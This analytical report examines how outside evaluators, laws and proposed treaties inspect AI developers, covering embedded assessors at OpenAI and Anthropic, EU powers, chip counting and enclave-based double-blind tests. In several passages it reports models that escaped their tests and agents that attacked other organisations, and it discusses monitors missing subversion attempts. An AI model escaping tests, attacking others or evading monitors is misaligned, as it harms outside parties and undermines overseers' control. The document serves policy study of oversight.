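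| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | For Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Company's power over reports | Redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Redaction of confidential information; Apollo also needs attestation to publish staff remarks |
| Evaluator's right to discuss redactions | May say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

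A narrow question can help inspectors, as it helped the smallpox inspectors in Atlanta. METR's assignment is well designed because OpenAI has little room to choose a well-behaved training run if it has to be the largest. METR may also set its own priorities within the run and sample the recorded attempts at tasks. If it read 3,000 attempts chosen at random and found nothing wrong, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 were bad. In a run of ten million attempts, that would still allow for nearly 10,000 bad ones.

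Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is harder to check because it covers everything the models did. The agreed access includes OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. The monitors may have missed some attempts, so Apollo will also need to search some unflagged records to say much about the claim.

Under the attestation rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong and, unlike a formal statement, doesn't commit the company. But suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in March. If Apollo cannot see the relevant logs and OpenAI declines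 to confirm the story, readers will learn that OpenAI would not confirm something, but perhaps not what it was.

### The September pledge

Several AI safety researchers immediately complained that these terms were nothing like an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Nobody from OpenAI has to sit in the room, but an employee with a complaint would have much the same reason to be cautious as a scientist interviewed in front of an Iraqi minder.

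That employee might also think of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. According to thezvi, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and now called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors haggling with the company over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised them. These two had seen the negotiations or the earlier investigation from the inside, though former employees in a dispute with a company are not neutral witnesses.

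OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and request company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims.

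This reply explains why the first assignments are narrow but does not dispute that they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was smaller than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that in October METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) METR had also asked for private interviews with staff. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

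The announcement came in the same week that California sued OpenAI, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such a case may well worry about unguarded remarks in a published report. Its lawyers' caution is understandable, but that caution makes such remarks harder for people to hear when they most want to know what happened.

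### How real is the risk of leaks?

Both companies say that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. METR has worked with four of the largest AI developers, and an employee who learned how one of them trains its models would still know it when visiting another. During the October talks, people discussed having company staff watch embedded teams as they worked, and barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Having staff watch the teams would bring back escorts, which OpenAI had already used in the summer's review of its monitoring system. The bar on working at two laboratories would quickly use up the supply of evaluators, because few people are both qualified and willing to do the work for a nonprofit's salary.

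METR took its own precautions before it moved into Anthropic's offices. According to METR, it sorts information into six levels of secrecy, gives unreleased models animal codenames and rehearses awkward questions with new staff. At Anthropic, its team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

These precautions have not always been enough. In March 2026 a METR researcher put an AI-written application online with a flaw that switched off its login check. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker found it, stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing power and partly because it was not paying for the credits. In May other attackers probed its systems while a fault made some sensitive model outputs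 accessible in principle. METR believes nobody took them. An independent researcher reported the fault, and METR paid a reward.

As far as METR knows, it has lost no company secrets, but it made ordinary mistakes that could lose some, so anyone who gives it valuable files has reason to worry. That is a reason to keep the files on the company's own computers, as Anthropic does by issuing laptops. An attacker who broke into METR's servers should then find much less. Restricting which employees the evaluators may talk to does little to prevent that sort of leak, though it does reduce what the evaluators could remember and repeat elsewhere.

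### What continuous presence does to notice

Companies get almost no notice of what evaluators open on their own laptops, so they have little chance to prepare a document before it is read. The Hugging Face investigators, by contrast, had waited nine days to hear that they could see fuller data. Embedded evaluators still give notice when they have to ask permission, whether for a detail of a model's architecture at Anthropic or for a conversation with someone who is not on OpenAI's list.

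A long stay also makes a false story harder to maintain. Soviet laboratory directors had to maintain theirs for only two days, while a company would have to do so for months, with evaluators able to question a different engineer each day. Some staff might respond by moving awkward discussions from the messaging system to the telephone. The evaluators might notice that a written conversation had stopped halfway, but they would have no record of the rest.

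Short assignments lose part of this benefit. Six weeks is less than 12% of a year, so Transluce would probably miss, on its first visit, a problem that appeared on one random day of the year and left no trace. But AI systems usually leave extensive logs, and a six-week visit can cover many months if the logs go back that far and the agreement lets the evaluators search them. OpenAI also knows each assessor's subject and finishing date in advance, which would help a manager who wanted to wait until the assessors had left.

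### Too much to read

Evaluators with access to everything an employee can see will have an enormous amount to read. Six people reading 250 words a minute for six hours a day would each day read about 540,000 words in total. A single agent's transcript of five million tokens, roughly 3.75 million words, would take all six about seven working days. The evaluators will have to leave most of the reading to AI, which brings the mistakes and possible bias that METR encountered when it used one of OpenAI's own models.

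Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought six people could not audit a leading AI laboratory and would spend most of their time just keeping up. "Treat the findings accordingly," he advised in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He may be too pessimistic, since the team can find something serious without reading everything. An employee who says "look at the run from last Tuesday" can save the team weeks. Anthropic lets staff talk to METR as they would to a colleague, which could easily prove more useful than the laptops. The approved lists at OpenAI make such tips less likely.

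### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is legal power. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot make them leave, and obstructing them is a crime. The OCC can fine a bank, order it to change its practices and remove its executives.

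METR has none of these powers. One advantage for the public is that METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential.

Resident examiners have also missed large problems despite their powers. The OCC had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost the bank more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the relevant figures out of routine reports. The examiners did not notice, and learned how big the traders' positions were from the press. The OCC had also known since 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints over sales incentives at Wells Fargo, where employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested. In a later review, the OCC criticised its own failure to pursue the complaints.

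Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings still unresolved. The Federal Reserve's examiners had seen much of what was wrong, but their superiors had not forced the bank to fix it quickly enough. An AI evaluator could also see problems go unfixed, and it would have no superiors to appeal to. METR might publish a clear warning about a model, and Anthropic would be free to disagree and carry on.

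Judging by the banking record, Krell's complaint about staff numbers looks only partly right. If 65 examiners with legal powers could overlook missing figures, six more people at Anthropic would not guarantee much. An independent way to check that the records were complete, such as the random tracing of messages that METR used at OpenAI, would matter more.

### Who pays, and who can end the visit

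METR has so far avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. It took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free computing credits from the companies, including those that the thief spent in March. Donors can make up for a lost fee, but METR still relies on the companies for access to their laboratories.

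Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, and that the work would include model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture also sells services built on Claude, so a damning report from Faculty could hurt its owner's sales. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's models. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets them. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, agrees that evaluators need to be independent for people to trust their reports.

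Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar question about independence. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, according to thezvi. Turning down that much money suggests independence, but a company that might later sell itself to its host still has a reason to avoid offending it. Goodfire's work is also mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

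Taking money from the inspected company need not compromise an inspector, as long as the company cannot withhold it. Banks fund the OCC through fees, which they must pay even if they dislike their examiners. AI companies, by contrast, choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers had signed a letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Trump has called the White House accord "morally binding", and most laws that will require outside audits have not yet taken effect.

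Anthropic would now find it harder to withdraw quietly than during the spring pilot, because it has told the public that METR is there and METR can publish its views on the company's practices. OpenAI could end its programme more quietly because the assignments are short. It would only have to let one finish and not arrange another.

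## Proposed laws and treaties for inspecting AI developers

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let officials demand access to the most capable AI models and fine developers that refuse. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and a bill in the US Senate would give the National Security Agency access to new models before their release. Treaty proposals go much further, and the most ambitious would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies.

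### What the European Union can demand

By May 2026 the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with powerful hacking skills, but had not gained access to it. OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that European regulators still depended on companies to volunteer access.

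Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to order a developer to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or, in serious cases, to take the model off the market. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

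The European Commission's *Article 92* requires each request for access to state its purpose and a deadline, so the developer always gets some warning, but the article sets no standard notice period. The AI Office must also consult a board of the EU's 27 member states before it evaluates a model, so the developer may hear of the plan before the request arrives.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to be given access to source code, weights, the computers that host the model and anything else the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. With those logs, the company could follow every test as closely as an escort would.

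The regulation does not list anything that a developer may withhold, although the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It protects secrets mainly by binding the experts to confidentiality. This lets the evaluators see more than they would under managed access, but the public may learn very little. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous year. This rule could be hard to apply strictly, because few people can evaluate these models and many of them have worked with the companies.

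A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also warns that the AI Office is short of staff, and cites a recommendation that the unit supervising these models grow to at least 160 people by 2030.

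### Whether officials can enter the building

Article 75a of the AI Act, added in 2026, allows officials to enter business premises, which Article 92 does not mention. The text, published on ai-act-law.eu as *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, also lets them copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. The police can help if someone obstructs the officials, and the AI Office must get a judge's permission where national law requires it. Its inspection powers come from a 2019 regulation on product safety that allows unannounced visits.

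These powers apply to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model, but not to the models themselves. They also cover only premises in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States, so European officials could demand the weights of a model held in San Francisco but could not enter the laboratory that trained it.

The AI Act also exempts some research, which limits its use against a secret project. In December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources said the summer's incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In those incidents, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and attacked other organisations.

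So far the Commission has started with requests for information, sending the first formal ones on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had recorded and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). By December it was considering formal investigations of both companies, but said it had sent them only requests for information.

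### Illinois and the Warner bill

The Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Because a yearly audit gives a company plenty of time to prepare, it is better suited to checking whether the company kept proper records all year than to catching a project someone wants to hide.

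Because the developer commissions the audit, the auditor may also worry about whether it will be hired again. Miles Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that supported the law. He has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", as with American bank examiners.

The Senate bill is part of a package that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced on 21 July 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA the weights of a powerful new model, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the NSA could recommend changes but could not block the release or require fixes. An executive order from June has a similar but voluntary scheme, with access up to 30 days before release. The law firm thought Warner's bills were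 unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ends.

| | EU evaluation of a model | EU visit to premises | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Proposed |
| Who inspects | AI Office or its chosen experts | AI Office, with police help if needed | NSA |
| Warning | Deadline set in each request | Possibly none | Developer knows its own release date |
| What the developer may withhold | Nothing specific, but the request must suit its purpose | Records irrelevant to the inspection, and anything outside the EU | Anything the NSA does not need to run the model |
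| Cost of refusal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines, and police may help officials get in | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available, after seven days to comply |

At the minimum rate in Warner's bill, it would take more than 240 years to fine Alphabet as much as the EU could in a single decision. The bill would allow higher fines, but the minimum alone would do little to deter a company of that size.

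A bigger weakness is that the duty begins only when a developer is about to release a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the main model involved was not on sale. A company could use such a model for its own research for years without having to show it to the NSA.

### Rival inspectors inside each company

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could already check whether the United States and China had slowed down, under a scheme it calls whole-lab inspection. Sceptics say neither country could check the other until somebody invents monitoring equipment that a government cannot trick.

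Each country would send inspectors to work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, examine equipment and question staff. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the company's chips were doing, which is roughly what a company's head of information security can see. The inspectors could use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trusted, to search the records for possible violations.

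The essay mainly targets AI research that AI systems do on their own, because it might produce better systems faster than people could control them. Inspectors would identify the jobs using the most computing power and check what they were for. They could limit how long agents work alone and monitor how much computing power the company uses to run its own models. They could also stop AI systems from starting training runs.

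The inspectors might also limit post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as coding or using a computer. They could measure how much a model improved and allow training only in approved subjects, such as medicine or resistance to misuse. AI Frontiers also suggests converting some data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones.

The case for whole-lab inspection relies heavily on records that companies already keep. AI Frontiers says most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and compares hiding a forbidden training run to getting a plane off a runway without the control tower noticing. But OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face to notice the attack by OpenAI's own agents. Inspectors who used the company's monitoring would miss what it misses. They might still detect violations better than the company did, because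 they would be looking for them full time.

AI Frontiers cites American and Russian missile inspections as a precedent. A closer one is the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where 30 American inspectors lived for 13 years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, they watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned SS-20, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This shows that rivals can accept each other's inspectors for years. But the Americans at Votkinsk were looking for a large missile at a factory gate, not reading the engineers' messages or deciding which of their ideas were too dangerous.

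### Whether the secrets leak anyway

AI Frontiers argues that determined governments can already get most of what AI companies know, in response to the objection that whole-lab inspection would give all of it to a rival country. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal messaging systems. A foreign government can bribe or threaten staff, break into networks or tamper with equipment before delivery.

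Such leaks don't show that full access would do little harm, because an inspector would get nearly everything at once, in searchable form, while a spy gets fragments, often late, and may go to prison. Companies also act as if they still have secrets worth keeping. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture even from the METR staff in its offices, and OpenAI does not let its assessors read its internal messages.

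The claim about American spying on Chinese AI companies also weakens the case for inspections. If spies could see nearly everything inside these companies, the US government would already know whether China was keeping its promises. If they could see only a little, the companies would have a lot to lose by admitting inspectors. The best reply is that a government can act publicly on an inspector's report without the risk of exposing a spy.

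The country with better methods would also lose more, since it has more to reveal. If the agreement collapsed, its rival could keep what it had learned. Both governments also know that the United States used equipment installed for UN inspectors in Iraq to collect its own intelligence, so each would probably treat the other's inspectors as spies. AI Frontiers may be right that fear of an AI disaster could make these risks acceptable, but they would still be high.

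### Finding hidden projects by counting chips

Inspectors at known companies would miss a project run elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes looking for such projects by counting chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so auditors could total the chips in their production and sales records and subtract those at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity use data would help them find the rest.

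If chip makers' records show 10 million chips and inspectors account for 98% of them, 200,000 are unaccounted for. These may have broken, changed hands or been smuggled abroad, but together they could fill a very large data centre. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 300 megawatts, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites. A hidden project with 1,000 chips would need only 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a small factory. Inspectors would have to account for 99.99% of the chips to rule out a project that small by counting.

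Inspectors had the same problem in the 1967 American warhead test, where a small discrepancy in total weight could have hidden most of a batch's bomb material. Chip counting could therefore expose a huge secret training run, which is mostly what AI Frontiers claims, but it would probably miss a small team testing a new method. The ban on AI-run research would have to cover such teams, because researchers often try ideas on a small scale first.

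Chips can also be misused without being moved, for example to run banned experiments in a data centre that is supposed to serve customers. Neither government is likely to list the chips at its secret military sites. AI Frontiers says that a country that is denied access could restrict the other's chip supplies or sabotage its AI projects. This would put pressure on a country that cheats, but it could also turn a dispute over access to one building into a conflict between two nuclear powers.

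*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 tools used by the nuclear inspectorate with possible AI versions. It rates the feasibility of formal chip inventories as low because they would need an organisation with the power to demand them. Its most practical suggestion is a database of public information, such as research papers, company announcements and chip shipments, which would need nobody's permission.

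### Data centre visits and special hardware

Earlier proposals mostly focused on data centres. In a 2024 survey, Akash Wasil and colleagues described ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres. Some, such as satellite images, need no permission from the suspected country. Others require the country to consent to inspections, or rely on chips that report their location or use.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that much of the ideal monitoring technology did not yet exist but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without it. Also in 2025, Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford assumed that states would try hard to cheat, but still thought that some agreements could be verified with existing hardware after a few years of preparation. They thought other agreements might be impossible to verify.

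Visitors to a data centre can count the chips, read the electricity meters and check the cabling, since a large training run needs very fast connections among thousands of chips. They cannot tell by looking at a rack what its chips were computing last week. Special hardware and software might help with that. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting held in May by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes several approaches:

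- Chips with built-in security can confirm which program they are running, but inspectors have to trust the manufacturer. A government with physical access to the chips might defeat them.
- Inspectors can record what went into a model and what came out, then repeat a sample of the work on their own machines. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic make exact copies difficult.
- Sensors on the power supply can give a rough idea of the kind of work under way without revealing much about the model.
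- A computer can prove that its memory is empty by storing random data that fills it and returning the data on request, which leaves no room for a hidden program.

The researchers were closest to proving which model was running. Proving claims about training, such as how much computing it used, still mostly required future research. The table roughly compares the proposals by the claims they could be used to check.

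| Claim | Data centre visits | Special hardware and sensors | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country has no large undeclared data centre | Only with satellites and chip records | No | Only with satellites and chip records |
| No training run exceeded an agreed size | Partly, from logs and power use | Perhaps, after more research | Yes, at the inspected company |
| Customers use the same model that evaluators tested | No | Probably soon | Partly, from company records |
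| Nobody at the company is working on a banned method | No | No | Possibly |

Only whole-lab inspection has much chance of checking the last claim, because the claim depends on what people and AI agents are trying to do. A power meter may show that a chip is training something, but not whether the result will be a better medical model or a model that is better at AI research.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many members. In their data, 95% of two-country treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other, while nearly half of the larger treaties used an international body. Inspectors from such bodies were eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The researchers therefore propose that the inspectorate monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing continuously, and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

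An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This would avoid the reluctance that has left the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections unused. But if 500 large data centres each set off one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to make more than one pointless visit a day on average. The inspectorate could set a threshold high enough to limit these visits, but a cheat might then learn how much computing would go unnoticed.

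### Looking for one banned project

Suppose a treaty bans companies from using AI agents to design better AI agents without human direction, and a company says it has no such project. The treaty could give inspectors two days on site after 24 hours' notice, or it could give them permanent desks and the access that AI Frontiers proposes.

| Evidence | With 24 hours' notice | With permanent presence |
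|---|---|---|
| Running jobs | Staff can stop them in minutes and restart them later | Inspectors can see them, but staff may give them innocent labels |
| Logs of past jobs | Staff can delete or edit them, perhaps leaving gaps | Staff cannot alter them unnoticed if inspectors receive copies as the system writes them |
| Trained models and code | Staff can copy them elsewhere and delete the originals | Copying may show in network records, but not if the work was always on another network |
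| Messages | Staff can delete them | Staff can talk in person or use private phones |
| What employees know | Managers can rehearse answers or send people on leave | Inspectors can question many people over months |
| Electricity bills and chip orders | Suppliers hold their own copies | Suppliers hold their own copies |
| Experiments on rented computers or at another organisation | Inspectors would probably never see them | Inspectors might notice a payment or a missing employee |

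A day's notice would give a company enough time to move or delete digital evidence. Copying a two-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. A ban on deleting or moving files would help only if somebody could enforce it from the moment of notice, for instance by keeping a second copy of the logs outside the company's control.

Even if the company's logs are accurate, inspectors are more likely to find a banned project the longer they stay. Suppose the company has 500,000 chips and the project uses 1,000 of them, or 0.2%, all year. Inspectors pick moments of chip use at random and find out what each was for. At 12 checks a day, a two-day visit would allow 24 checks and give them about a 5% chance of finding the project. Permanent inspectors would make 1,500 checks in 125 working days and have about a 95% chance.

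Random checks would work better than the essay's plan to examine the biggest jobs, because a company could split its project into thousands of small jobs, none large enough to be examined.

The inspectors would also have to distinguish banned research from ordinary work. When an AI agent improves a training program, the code could look much the same whether the agent is doing banned research or fixing a bug. Inspectors based permanently at the company could ask why somebody started the job and compare the answer with messages from that week, but after a two-day visit they might have only the company's explanation.

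Neither version is good at detecting work done elsewhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cheating company would run the project on somebody else's computers. The chance of detection then falls to about 2% for the short visit and 48% for the permanent team. If the inspectors find nothing in either case, an initial suspicion of 20% falls to 19.6% after the visit, or to about 12% after the permanent team has been there for half a year.

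### Testing a model without seeing it

Inspectors in all these schemes see secrets and must promise to keep them. In August 2026 AVERI and Google announced a test in which neither side saw the other's secrets. AVERI had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google did not see the questions or answers, and AVERI did not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a similar test with its own questions.

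An evaluator normally sends questions through the developer's service, so the developer could later train its models on them, even by accident. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator that had received a leading model's unprotected weights just to keep its questions secret.

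The two sides instead used an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software inside. If anyone changes the software, the fingerprint changes. Both sides check the fingerprint before they send anything in. Google then supplied the encrypted model and AVERI supplied the encrypted questions, and the code could run only after both sides had approved it. AVERI received the answers and graded them.

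Each side may also want to hide parts of its own code. The design allows this if the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding numbers, and cannot send data out. AVERI could then approve code that it could not fully read.

Google knew about the test well in advance, but it could not train the model on the questions because the enclave kept them hidden, even without an unannounced visit.

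The pilot did not fully match the design. Google's model used some of the company's own software, and replacing all of it would have taken too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect or restrict every part. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that its fingerprint matched the published code. Google's own service checked and signed the chip's report.

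Trask and colleagues acknowledge all three problems, which together weaken the main guarantee that nobody can cheat unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this test, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model and took part in the checking. AVERI had better protection than a contract alone would give, but it still had to trust Google more than an inspector would want to trust a hostile host. Britain and Norway had tried to avoid a similar problem by building their information barrier together.

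The test also did not show that Google's customers were using exactly the same model. An evaluator could get some evidence of this by comparing answers to harmless questions inside and outside the enclave. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that could link a model's answers to a particular set of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and nobody published a score, so the public learned almost nothing about the model's safety. Brundage said AVERI had taken no payment for the work. The secrecy is understandable because the pilot was a test of the method, but after a real audit on these terms, the public would have to rely on what the auditor or the company said.

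The method has improved quickly. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British government's AI institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* and MINT Research. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues still thought such tests needed to become much more efficient before they could work for leading models. The encryption in the Google test should slow the computing by less than 5%, and legal work and code review took up more of the effort. But the test ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues have not yet connected enclaves on that scale.

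An enclave might eventually help inspectors search for a banned research project. The company could load its messages and computing logs, and the inspectors could load a search program that both sides had approved. The enclave would release only a list of suspicious entries, or just their number, so rival inspectors would learn far less than they would by inspecting the whole lab. But the enclave could prove only that the program had searched the files the company supplied, and a company with a banned project would have a strong reason to leave some out.
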